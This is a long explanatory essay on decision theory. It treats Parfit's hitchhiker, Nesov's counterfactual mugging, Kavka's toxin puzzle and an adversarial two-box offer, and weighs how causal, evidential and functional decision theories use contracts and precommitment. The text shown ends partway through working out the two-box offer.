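Sandholm and Lesser observe that a buyer or supplier may also hold off withdrawing in the hope that the other will withdraw first and pay the fee. Once in town, the traveller no longer has this reason to hold off, because the driver has already done his part and can't withdraw.

They also mention fees that increase over time, although they analyse only fixed ones. In the desert case, a fee of $100 until she gets into the car and $1,001 from then on would leave her free to take a better offer before the ride and still make her promise credible. This assumes that she cannot dodge the fee. If she could be made to pay only a quarter of the time, the later fee would have to be more than $4,000. Full commitment is the limiting case in which both parties' fees are so high that neither would ever withdraw.

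### An agent that pays without a contract

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a rational traveller would not need an enforceable contract. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" A driver who reads the traveller accurately is in effect working out what that function will output in town. If the output is "refuse", he will probably leave her to die; if it is "pay", he will probably take her to town, and she will lose $1,000. So an FDT agent pays, even though it is already safe by then.

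They object that precommitment takes foresight and planning and can use up resources, whereas an FDT agent just acts as it would have committed itself to act. The need for foresight matters more than the expense. Suppose the only contract available costs $300 and the traveller has to buy it before she sets out, when her chance of breaking down is 1 in 10,000. The contract is then worth about $98 to her, so if she is a causal agent, she is right by her own standards not to buy it. If she does break down, she will probably die, whereas an FDT agent who also spent nothing will probably survive.

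This commitment is free only if the driver can predict whether the agent will pay in town. If his guess is no better than a coin toss, his decision does not depend on whether she will pay, and FDT gives her no reason to do so. A contract still works with such a driver if he can read it.

FDT also has a theoretical gap that CDT does not have. To compare its options, an FDT agent has to ask what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not give, which is like asking what would happen if 7 were even. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, and call this gap FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the ordinary rules of mathematical proof cannot fill the gap, because under those rules anything follows from a mathematical falsehood.

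### A useful disposition or a rational act

Causal theorists can accept that the traveller would be better off as someone who pays, but they deny that this makes paying rational. Parfit made this distinction to defend the Self-interest Theory, on which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. He imagines that an armed robber threatens to shoot his children unless he opens his safe, and will probably kill them all whatever Parfit does. Parfit drinks a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats and torture no longer work on him and the robber can only flee. It was rational to take the drug, but what Parfit does under its influence is still irrational.

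On this view, it would be rational for the traveller to make herself trustworthy while in the desert, but still irrational for her to pay in town. Parfit uses the robbery to reject the principle that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it was rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to lose it. The traveller could not appeal to this principle even if it were true, because once in town she would gain $1,000 by ceasing to be trustworthy. Parfit, by contrast, has good reason to stay insane while the robber is in the house.

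Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had precommitted. They add that a theory whose followers should, by its own standards, stop using it is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. Causal theorists will reject the first claim, as they do in Newcomb's problem. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the related objection that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another. Paying in town is such an option, since the traveller knows that it will leave her exactly $1,000 poorer.

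Whether FDT agents do better depends on when one starts counting. Like Greene, Schwarz distinguishes comparing acts from comparing decision theories, but he regards comparing theories as a question for an engineer designing an agent. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes imagining each theory enforced across a whole population and comparing the results. If the theories were enforced on travellers still waiting in the desert, the payers would come out $979,010 ahead on average, but if they were enforced on travellers who had already reached town, the refusers would come out $1,000 ahead.

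Many people feel the traveller should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying is equivalent to taking only one box when both boxes are transparent and full, yet most people would take both boxes. They suggest that people may respond differently to the two cases because dying in the desert is vivid, or because paying nothing would betray someone who saved your life. If betrayal explains the difference, the intuition is weak evidence for FDT, because it concerns a traveller who cares about more than money and survival.

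CDT can recommend that a traveller with a conscience pay. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about what happens to others. If the traveller would feel bad enough about cheating her rescuer to give up $1,000 to avoid the feeling, she will pay, and a driver who judges her accurately will stop. Her guilt works like a penalty of more than $1,000 that is certain to be enforced and that nobody can negotiate down. But she must have this conscience before the driver looks at her, because an agent who follows CDT and reaches town without one has no reason to acquire one.

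## Counterfactual mugging: a contract made before the coin is tossed

The hitchhiker has already had her ride when she has to pay, but Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether an agent should pay when it has received nothing and never will. An honest, infallible predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. On tails, it explains these rules and asks for the $100. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet the predictor again.

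Paying now would gain the agent nothing. Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost all branches of a quantum universe, which rules out the possibility that copies of the agent in other branches might collect the prize. A causal agent therefore keeps its $100, and so does an evidential agent, since it already knows that the coin landed tails.

Before the toss, being an agent that would pay is worth

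½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

An agent that would refuse gets nothing on either side of the coin.

### A forfeit of $1,000

According to Nesov, an agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses the predictor's request for $100. If the coin then landed tails, paying would cost $100 and refusing would cost $1,000, so a causal agent would pay. Any penalty above $100 would be enough if the third party were certain to collect it.

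A causal agent that hears about the game in time will sign the contract, because signing causes the predictor to expect payment. It would pay up to $4,950 to do so. With a fee of $3,000, it ends up $7,000 ahead on heads and $3,100 behind on tails, an average gain of $1,950.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right about payers and refusers with probability *R*, signing is worth 5,000(2*R* − 1) − 50 dollars. That is $4,850 at 99 per cent accuracy and $3,950 at 90 per cent, and it falls to zero at 50.5 per cent.

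*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent problem that needs only a card game and a shrewd opponent. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how she thinks, then states the probability that it is high, and Alice pays the square of that probability in dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and pay nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she pays $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never showed a card, Bob would always say one half and she would pay 25 cents. A causal agent holding a low card will show it, so before the deal it would pay up to 25 cents for a contract that stops it from showing the card.

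### When signing is still worthwhile

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast on Monday, tosses the coin on Tuesday morning and announces the result on Wednesday. The agent knows the rules from the start, and a broker offers it the $1,000 forfeit contract for free.

Signing on Sunday will influence the forecast, so it is worth $4,950 to a causal agent. It is worth the same to an evidential agent, which would also refuse to pay on Wednesday if unbound.

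By Tuesday afternoon the forecast is fixed, but the agent doesn't know what it was or how the coin landed. Let *c* be a causal agent's credence that the predictor expects it to pay. The agent expects $5,000*c* without the contract and $5,000*c* − $50 with it, since signing gives it an even chance of having to hand over $100. So it won't sign, whatever *c* is. An evidential agent treats signing as evidence of what the predictor predicted. It expects $4,950 if it signs and nothing if it doesn't, so it signs.

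On Wednesday, once the agent knows the coin landed tails, signing would simply cost it $100.

| When the agent can sign | Value to a causal agent | Value to an evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| After the forecast, before it learns the result | −$50 | +$4,950 |
| After it learns that the coin landed tails | −$100 | −$100 |

The evidential agent did not need a contract in Newcomb's problem, because it was going to take one box anyway. It needs one here because it will know how the coin landed by the time it has to choose. Either agent can still benefit from signing after the toss. In Nesov's version, the predictor tosses the coin before making its forecast, so a causal agent could gain by signing between the two, as long as it had not heard the result.

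The evidential agent is also better off not knowing the result. If it had to answer the predictor on Tuesday, it would agree to pay on tails and expect $4,950. If it hears the result first, it will refuse, so on Tuesday it expects $0. It would therefore pay not to hear the result. In discussing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares count it in favour of functional decision theory that its followers never pay to avoid information, since economists generally hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make it worse off.

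### A contract for games nobody has described

Nesov's agent cannot use any of this because it learns of the game too late. Even an agent that had once imagined the game would probably not have prepared for it. A contract covering only this game is worth $4,950 multiplied by the chance of being in it, so paying a lawyer $50 to draw one up is worthwhile only if that chance is more than 1 in 99.

The alternative is a general contract. A commenter on Nesov's post proposes a rule that could serve as the contract: if there is an action that my past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and my present preferences, I will take it. The commenter then points out that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin would land tails, and so would not have committed to paying. The contract therefore must specify what the past self is assumed to know.

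A causal agent might sign a contract like this: "If someone's treatment of me depends on a prediction of my behavior, and they gathered the evidence for that prediction after today, I will do whatever it would have been best to bind myself to do, given today's probabilities. If I don't, I forfeit $100,000." The contract is limited to evidence gathered after today because signing it cannot influence a prediction based on older evidence.

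But today's probabilities may not cover a game the agent has never thought of. *Embedded Agency* raises this difficulty for updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. The theory "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations." The contract could instead refer to the odds the agent would have given today if someone had described the game without revealing the result. Someone would have to reconstruct those odds years later, and the holder of the $100,000 would have to accept the answer. As with the hitchhiker's penalty, the contract is of little use if the third party can't tell whether the signer broke it.

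A general contract also exposes the signer to several risks:

- **Impostors.** Anyone can claim to have tossed a coin and ask for $100. Nesov replies that the commitment covers only the situation he describes, not everyone who asks, but a signer may be unable to tell the difference. If it can't, the contract is worth having only while there are fewer than 49.5 frauds for every honest game, and a contract that became widely known would attract frauds.
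- **Predictors with the opposite taste.** Another commenter imagines "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Nesov's predictor. If a fraction *p* of the predictors that the agent will meet are of this kind, signing is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars per meeting and not signing is worth 10,000*p*. Signing is better only if *p* is below about 33 per cent. (A commenter who worked this out got 31 per cent, by counting the $100 as $1,000.) Predictors that punish refusal would make the contract more valuable.
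- **Terrible demands.** In one commenter's version, the predictor would have revealed on heads how to build a safe artificial intelligence, and on tails it asks the agent to murder fifteen people. Another commenter answers that someone who seems to face such a choice has more likely gone insane. A sensible signer would cap what the contract can require, and would lose the benefit of any honest game with higher stakes.

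### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor reports that the digit is 8 and asks the agent for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to an agent it expected to hand over the $100 when the digit was even. Before the report, the agent was logically uncertain about the digit, meaning that mathematics already settled its value but the agent had not worked it out.

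An agent that has not calculated the digit will assign a probability of 1/2 to its being even, so a contract signed before the forecast is again worth $4,950. But this agent can end its uncertainty at any time by calculating the digit. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) considers a clever agent to which the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1. It seems that this agent should refuse to pay. But a less capable agent that could not calculate the digit would have programmed the clever agent to pay. The post tentatively suggests that the program should keep its maker's odds when it faces the mugging, and calculate the digit only if someone offers it a straightforward bet. In effect, the maker has signed the contract on the program's behalf. A maker that is a causal agent has a reason to do this only if the forecast has not yet been made.

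It is harder to say what the predictor is predicting in this version. With a coin, the predictor can work out what the agent would do if told "tails". But if the digit is in fact odd, an agent that checks will find that it is odd. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* includes the objection that there is then no defined answer to what the agent would have done if it had checked and found the digit even.

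Nesov proposes that the predictor alter the agent's program by finding the step that calculates the digit and replacing its result with "even", then see whether the altered program pays. Take the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and an agent that plans to pay only if the digit is odd. Running its program unaltered would show it paying, though it would never pay when the predictor actually asks. The altered program refuses, so the agent gets no prize. Commenters doubt that there is always a single correct way to alter a program like this, and one asks how the predictor would work out what an agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov accepts that this would take far more drastic changes. A simpler repair is for the predictor to check only what the agent would do if it were *told* that the digit is even. Another is to pick the digit at random, which makes the game much like a coin toss again.

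The value of a contract depends on which test the predictor uses. Suppose a causal agent calculates the digit first and signs only if it is odd. A predictor that only checks for a signature will pay $10,000 half the time and never collect anything, so the agent averages $5,000, which is $50 more than it would average by signing without knowing the digit. A predictor that checks what would have happened if the calculation had come out even will pay nothing, because the agent would not have signed and would have refused to pay.

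### The agent that never signed

Everyone so far agrees that an agent should sign the contract if it can do so before the coin is tossed, but they disagree about an agent that never had the chance.

One argument for paying appeals to regret. If the coin had landed heads and the predictor had withheld the $10,000 because the agent would have refused to pay, the agent would have wished it were the kind that pays. A commenter on Nesov's post argues that because heads and tails were equally likely, the agent should want to be that kind, and that the only way to be so is to pay when asked. Another commenter swaps the sums. If the prize were $100 and the demand $10,000, an agent that refuses would have the same regret on heads, but nobody should accept that bet. Regret about one outcome therefore proves little. The argument has to average over both outcomes, and a causal agent that has seen the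 coin land tails no longer gives heads any weight.

Another commenter, who works on AI, argues that refusing to pay is unstable because any agent that refuses will rewrite itself to pay. But a causal agent would do this only for future games, as with Son-of-CDT, not the one it is already in.

The same disagreement appears in the comments on DiGiovanni (2023), *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. A commenter called interstice argues that causal agents will end up with fewer resources unless they commit in advance to paying in all such cases, which would make them behave like the agents their theory was supposed to rule out. DiGiovanni replies that committing is worthwhile when it causes others to treat you better, but that this gives you no reason to pay if you had no opportunity to commit. He expects that agents who pay anyway would be selected against.

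His point about reasons is consistent with CDT, but his claim about selection is weaker. Nesov's predictor responds to an agent's disposition regardless of how the agent acquired it, so across many one-off games, agents disposed to pay would average $4,950 more than refusers. They would do worse only if tails came up far more often than heads, or if most of the people asking for money were frauds.

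*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) identifies two changes that a theory needs if its followers are to act as they would have bound themselves to. They must evaluate the rule they follow instead of the single act, and stop conditioning on what they have observed. The second change alone is not enough for a causal agent, which refused to sign on Tuesday, before it knew how the coin had landed. Schwarz groups together several theories that tell an agent to choose as a successful, suitably disposed agent would, including functional decision theory and a rule that Meacham considers.

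*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* offers a way to keep both intuitions by treating paying as something like cooperating with one's past self, separate from decision theory. A causal theorist could accept this as a description of someone who values keeping faith with their earlier plans. That description is harder to apply to Nesov's agent, whose past self had never heard of the game and had no plan. A reply to the post objects that it concedes too much, because it allows that we should force our future selves to be irrational when a better account of rationality might show that paying is rational.

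Some of the intuition in favour of paying may come from features that Nesov excludes. A commenter imagines that a lottery company comes to your house with its last two tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you for $100. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Most people would pay him, and the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. But as others point out, you will keep dealing with Bob and will want more such favours from him. He has also spent $100 on your behalf, whereas the predictor has spent nothing.

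A causal agent might have a reason to pay if it could be inside the predictor's simulation, as in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent being asked for the money, but only when the coin lands heads. An agent being asked may then be real, if the coin landed tails, or simulated, if it landed heads. If it is simulated, paying causes the real agent to receive $10,000. A causal agent that cares about the real one should pay if its chance of being simulated is above 1 in 101. At even odds, paying is worth $4,950, the same as the contract. However, Nesov notes that the predictor may be able to work out the decision without such a simulation.

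### Many muggings

Paying seems more natural when the game is repeated. A comment on Nesov's post cites a case that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. The beggar wants a penny, and the god gives a gold coin to travellers who would have given a penny to a beggar.

If Nesov's game were played on ten days, an agent that always paid would expect to gain $49,500. It would lose money, $1,000 in total, only if the coin landed tails all ten times, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. But a causal agent has a reason to pay today only if the payment affects what happens later, so the expected gain is not enough by itself.

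A causal agent can have reason to pay if the predictor bases its predictions on the agent's record. Suppose a single refusal would end all future prizes, and that after each game there is a fixed chance *d* of another. Paying $100 now preserves future games with an expected value of 4,950*d*/(1 − *d*) dollars, so the agent should pay if *d* is above about 2 per cent.

A predictor that reads the agent's reasoning directly does not need a record. Whether paying today helps then depends on what the agent expects of itself. If it expects to keep paying until it refuses once, and never to pay again after that, it pays today because refusing would lose it every later prize. If it expects to refuse tomorrow whatever it does today, it refuses today because paying would gain it nothing. The predictor forecasts correctly in both cases, and CDT does not guarantee that the agent will end up in the better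 one.

If the agent knows which game will be the last, it will refuse to pay in that game and, by backward induction, in every earlier one. A contract signed before the first forecast, with a penalty of more than $100 for each refusal, prevents this. For ten games, a causal agent would pay up to $49,500 for such a contract.

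## The toxin puzzle: whether resolve can replace a contract

The contracts in the earlier cases all work by penalizing the agent for backing out. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a case in which such contracts are not allowed. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she knows is reliable will check for this intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she is free to change her mind. The money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink.

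Suppose that a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000.

| | She drinks | She does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner found the intention | +$990,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| The scanner found no intention | −$10,000 | $0 |

She would happily accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the scan is over, and she is $10,000 better off not drinking, whatever the scan found.

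### Why she cannot form the intention

The argument that a causal agent cannot win the money goes as follows:

1. Tomorrow afternoon, nothing she does will affect whether she has been paid.
2. She will therefore have no reason to drink the toxin, and a good reason not to.
3. A causal agent acts on the balance of such reasons, so she will not drink it.
4. She knows all this tonight.
5. Nobody can intend to do something that they know they will choose not to do.
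6. So at midnight she will not intend to drink it, and the billionaire will not pay.

The fifth step depends on what an intention is. Kavka thinks that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. If they were commands to oneself, she could just give the command at midnight. He compares intentions to beliefs. A reward for intending to drink is not a reason to drink, just as a reward for believing something is not evidence that it is true. She can't get round this by planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink and at most intends to form that intention.

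*A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem* points out that intending to do something does not guarantee doing it. A competitive high jumper, for example, can intend to clear a bar that she will probably knock down. But if she knocks it down, she will have failed despite trying, whereas the woman with the toxin expects to decide not to drink it.

The scanner is like a driver in the desert who can detect lies but cannot otherwise predict what the hitchhiker will do. Both respond to a sincere intention and can do nothing if the agent later changes her mind. An evidential agent would also not drink, because by the afternoon she would already know whether she had been paid.

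### A side bet

In Kavka's story, the agent's son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that she give herself a separate incentive to drink the toxin. She could promise someone who would never release her from the promise, sign an agreement to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she refuses.

A much smaller penalty would do. Suppose she bets $10,001 tonight that she will drink the toxin, and she is certain that she would have to pay if she lost. Tomorrow afternoon, drinking will be better than not drinking by a dollar, so the second step of the argument is false. She can expect and intend to drink, and end up $990,000 better off. If there were only a 50% chance that she would have to pay after losing, the stake would have to be more than $20,000. A causal agent would pay up to $990,000 to make a suitable bet, but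 only before midnight.

But the billionaire's contract forbids such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting, so the agent has to rely on resolve alone.

She might try promising herself that she will drink. Kavka allows that this could work for someone who takes pride in never releasing herself from such promises. The hurt to her pride from breaking the promise would then act as a penalty, provided it was worse than a day's illness. Most people release themselves more easily. Some philosophers argue that intending to drink already amounts to such a promise, which would make drinking rational. Levy rejects this argument in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, on the grounds that an intention is not a promise to oneself.

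### Gauthier and McClennen on keeping to a plan

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that most philosophers agree an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to, and names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the main dissenters.

Gauthier's view grew out of his work on cooperation. As Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Gauthier asks what kind of agent it is best to be. A *straightforward maximiser* keeps an agreement only if doing so is best at the time. A *constrained maximiser* is disposed to keep agreements for their own sake, provided she expects enough cooperation from others.

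Suppose two people each get 3 units if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. A straightforward maximiser never cooperates, because refusing gets her one unit more whatever her partner does. A constrained maximiser cooperates if she expects more from it than the 1 unit she would get if nobody cooperated. If her partner cooperates with probability *p*, she expects 3*p* units from cooperating, so *p* must be above one third. When people can recognise each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 3 units each and two straightforward maximisers get 1 each. Gauthier concludes that if it is rational to agree to cooperate, it is also rational to keep the agreement.

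He later applied a similar test to individual plans. It is rational to continue with a plan as long as doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The woman who drinks the toxin ends up with the equivalent of $990,000, and if she had never planned to drink it she would have nothing, so she should drink. (The test does not require her to carry out a threat that has failed, since that would usually leave her worse off than if she had never made it.)

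But tomorrow afternoon she has a better option than either of these. The money is already in her account, so if she doesn't drink the toxin she will have $1,000,000 and feel well. Gauthier can reply that someone who reasons this way would have failed the scan and so could never have had the full million. This gives her a good reason, before midnight, to want to reason differently. A causal theorist will say that it gives her no reason to drink afterwards, just as it can be rational to take Parfit's drug but irrational to act as one does under its influence.

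McClennen distinguishes *sophisticated* from *resolute* choice. A sophisticated chooser, like Strotz's consistent planner, considers only plans that she will actually follow. A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and lets it determine her later choices. McClennen defends resoluteness on practical grounds. A resolute chooser would gain $990,000 from the billionaire, while a sophisticated one would gain nothing. If the billionaire allowed side bets, the sophisticated chooser could gain the same amount, minus the cost of arranging a bet.

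This shows that resoluteness would be worth having, which a causal agent already believes at midnight, but not how she could drink the toxin while still thinking that leaving it would be better. McClennen answers that a resolute person's later preferences take account of her plan, so she prefers drinking as planned to abandoning the plan. If that preference is strong enough to outweigh the illness, CDT also recommends drinking. The disagreement is then about what she values, and she needs no new theory of choice.

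### Bratman on regret

Michael Bratman believes that plans have some authority over later choices, but not enough to make her drink the toxin. According to Alberts in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman rejects both resolution and sophistication. Resolution is too strict because it doesn't let people change course when their ranking of the options changes. Sophistication cannot explain why people should sometimes stick to a plan despite their current ranking.

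In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he argues instead that an agent has reason to stick to a plan if, once it is over, she would be glad she had stuck to it and would regret having given it up. Suppose a student plans to stop watching television at eleven because she has an exam in the morning. At eleven she would rather watch another episode, but she should stop, because she knows that tomorrow she will be glad if she did and sorry if she didn't.

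Drinking the toxin fails this test. By the evening, a woman who drank it is ill and knows that she would have had the million anyway. She is glad she intended to drink but wishes she hadn't gone through with it. Bratman therefore agrees with Kavka that she should not drink. Gauthier could object that she doesn't regret the plan as a whole, which made her rich. But by the afternoon she only has to decide whether to carry out the plan's last step, and she would keep the money without it.

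The same test does not help the borrower or the hitchhiker if they care only about their own interests. After the lender or driver has done his part, a borrower or hitchhiker who paid would later wish she had kept the money. Bratman's kind of resolve works against temptation, where a preference changes briefly and then changes back. The borrower's preferences never change, so she does not expect to regret keeping the money.

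Bratman also stresses that people often carry out plans without thinking about them again. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he argues for judging habits of not reconsidering plans partly by their consequences. He also tries to avoid "rule-worship", which is following a useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments of this kind, including some that judge an agent's way of deliberating first and her acts second.

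A causal agent can have good reason not to reconsider a plan. If reviewing it would take $15 worth of her time and could save her at most $10, she should carry it out. But reviewing the plan to drink could save her $10,000, and would take almost no time because she worked out the answer the night before. If she drank out of habit, the habit would have kept her from making a choice, and under CDT she would have chosen not to drink.

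Hinchman (2017) asks why a person's perspective when she is about to act should not determine what is rational for her. He answers that someone who commits herself to a course of action expects to be "swept along" by the story she tells about herself. This may explain how people ordinarily follow through. But it would help the woman at midnight only if she expected the story to keep her to her decision even though she could easily reopen it.

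### Spohn's early decision

Wolfgang Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, when he developed his own version of CDT. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that a causal agent should drink the toxin and take one box. He thinks the usual analysis leaves out the decision itself, which is an event with its own effects.

In his diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects. If the woman decides only when standing in front of the vial, her decision determines whether she drinks but comes too late to affect the scan, so she should decide not to drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and what she does the next day. Deciding to drink is then worth $990,000 and deciding not to is worth nothing, so CDT recommends deciding to drink, and that decision leads her to drink the next afternoon.

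Spohn then removes the decision from the diagram, leaving only the act and its surroundings. An arrow now runs from drinking the toxin to the scan, which happens earlier. He explains that this arrow reflects the two events' common cause, the agent's decision, and not backwards causation.

Spohn compares three stories about smoking. In the first, smoking causes cancer, so you should not smoke. In the second, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless, so under CDT you may as well smoke. In the third, the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Spohn says a rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. He thinks the toxin puzzle is like the third case, because what matters is the state of mind that leads to the act.

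The comparison also shows where Spohn's argument is vulnerable. Knowing that an intention is profitable does not produce it, just as knowing that a desire is harmful does not make it go away. Spohn has shown what a causal agent should decide if she can settle the matter before midnight, but Kavka questions whether she can.

Spohn builds this ability into his definition of a decision. He says that someone who has decided refuses to reconsider, and even excludes the thought that she might. In his formal models, each act has exactly one decision as its direct cause. He considers a fiancée who sincerely promises to marry and changes her mind two weeks later. An observer can say that she decided twice, but she could not have expected this when she made the promise. By Spohn's definition, someone who expects to decide again has not yet decided. A causal agent expects to choose again tomorrow afternoon,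 so she has not decided at midnight.

As evidence that people can decide early, he says they often go to bed with a plan and carry it out the next morning, or choose a holiday many months ahead. But such plans usually still look good when the time comes, so they are little evidence of whether someone could carry out a plan that by then looked $10,000 worse than the alternative.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts for the sake of argument that ideally rational agents can bind themselves to take one box. He says that such an agent would make no decision in front of the boxes and would "blindly execute" the earlier plan. If the same is true of the toxin case, the agent's midnight decision binds her by removing an option. Spohn could still call the drinking rational because a rational decision caused it, but he would be assuming that she can bind herself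 just by making a decision.

This device is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, because the agent usually learns of the boxes after the prediction. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to the many beliefs people hold without ever having thought about them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but says that it does not affect the toxin puzzle, where the agent hears about the offer in time to commit.

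### One commitment for every case

The recent post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes a single commitment that would cover all these cases. Its author calls this "the great commitment": from now on, always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who made it last year would drink the toxin tomorrow, and would therefore be able to intend tonight to drink it. The author thinks that people who make this commitment will act as functional decision theory recommends, without having to accept that their acts are rational in themselves. (The author prefers a different account, and offers this one as a way of making the theory's recommendations easier to accept.)

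The post treats the commitment as a psychological change, a growing attachment to being loyal to one's past self. It gives the example of telling yourself to get up early, which can make you do it even if you don't feel like it in the morning. It also argues that people need not worry much about predictions based on evidence from before they made the commitment, because nobody has studied them closely enough for such predictions to matter.

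The author tests the idea on a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. Taking the right box will cover your home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box because he expected you to choose the right box on seeing it. If you had been committed to taking the left box, there would almost certainly have been no bomb and no mess. So unless death is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as cleaning up, you would have wanted to be committed to the left box. The great commitment therefore requires you to take the left box, although you can see the bomb. The author says it is an empirical question whether anyone could do so.

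An obvious objection is that the commitment is only a memory by the time it matters. The woman with the toxin remembers committing herself to drinking it, much as she might remember a friend's advice to drink it, and she still has to choose whether to drink. People often resolve to wash the dishes tomorrow and then don't, usually from weakness of will. But a causal agent who doesn't drink the toxin is doing what her theory recommends.

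People keep some resolutions, so the objection does not prove that resolve never works. It shows that remembering a commitment is not enough, because something must also make her act on it, such as the strong feeling of loyalty that the post describes. A computer program could carry out a stored plan without reevaluating it, but then its programmer would have bound it.

It is also unclear whether a general commitment would be beneficial. Schwarz imagines a demon who offers the usual two boxes but has filled the closed one only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, so people who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000 and people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. With perfect predictors, a one-boxing disposition gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 here, so it makes more money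 overall only if the original problem is slightly more common. A commenter replies that people often reward others for being trustworthy, while demons like this are rare. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity and their reputation, so everyday trust may be weaker evidence for functional decision theory than it seems.

### What a causal agent would need

If the woman is still a causal decision theorist tomorrow afternoon, cares only about money and her health, and would affect nothing else by drinking, she will not drink. Resolve cannot change this, because by definition it leaves her options and their consequences unchanged. Gauthier and McClennen can say that she should follow a different theory, but they cannot show that her own theory permits her to drink.

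She could drink for causal reasons if drinking had a further effect. Suppose she expects similar offers in future and knows that if she backs out once, she will never again believe her own intentions. If after each offer there is a fixed chance *d* of another, drinking today preserves offers worth 990,000*d*/(1 − *d*) dollars, so drinking is worthwhile when *d* is above 1 per cent. As with repeated counterfactual muggings, this reason disappears if she knows which offer will be the last.

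Otherwise, she must care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, and care enough before midnight for the scanner to detect the intention. CDT would recommend giving herself this attitude tonight if she could, but she would then have attached a penalty to backing out. The attitude must also be strong enough for the case. Someone who would give up to $5,000 to avoid breaking her word could credibly promise to repay the $1,100 loan or to pay the driver his $1,000, but she could not intend to drink the toxin, because a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000.

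## The adversarial offer: what it costs to be unable to bind oneself

In the cases so far, a causal agent that could not bind itself missed out on a gain. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two offers on which such an agent loses money, even though it could refuse them at no cost. A causal agent may never face Newcomb's problem, because nobody profits from giving away millions. But someone who can forecast the agent's choices profits from these two offers, and so has a reason to make them.

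### Two boxes for a dollar each

A seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to take. Both think her prediction has a 75 per cent chance of being right. The buyer cares only about expected money and has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

If she expected him to take B1, the money is in B2, and if she expected him to take nothing, both boxes contain $3. A causal agent buys because she never leaves both boxes empty.

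Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be his credences that she forecast B1, B2 and no purchase. He can no longer affect her forecast, so CDT values his options as follows:

- Buying B1: $3 × (*p*₀ + *p*₂) − $1
- Buying B2: $3 × (*p*₀ + *p*₁) − $1
- Buying nothing: $0

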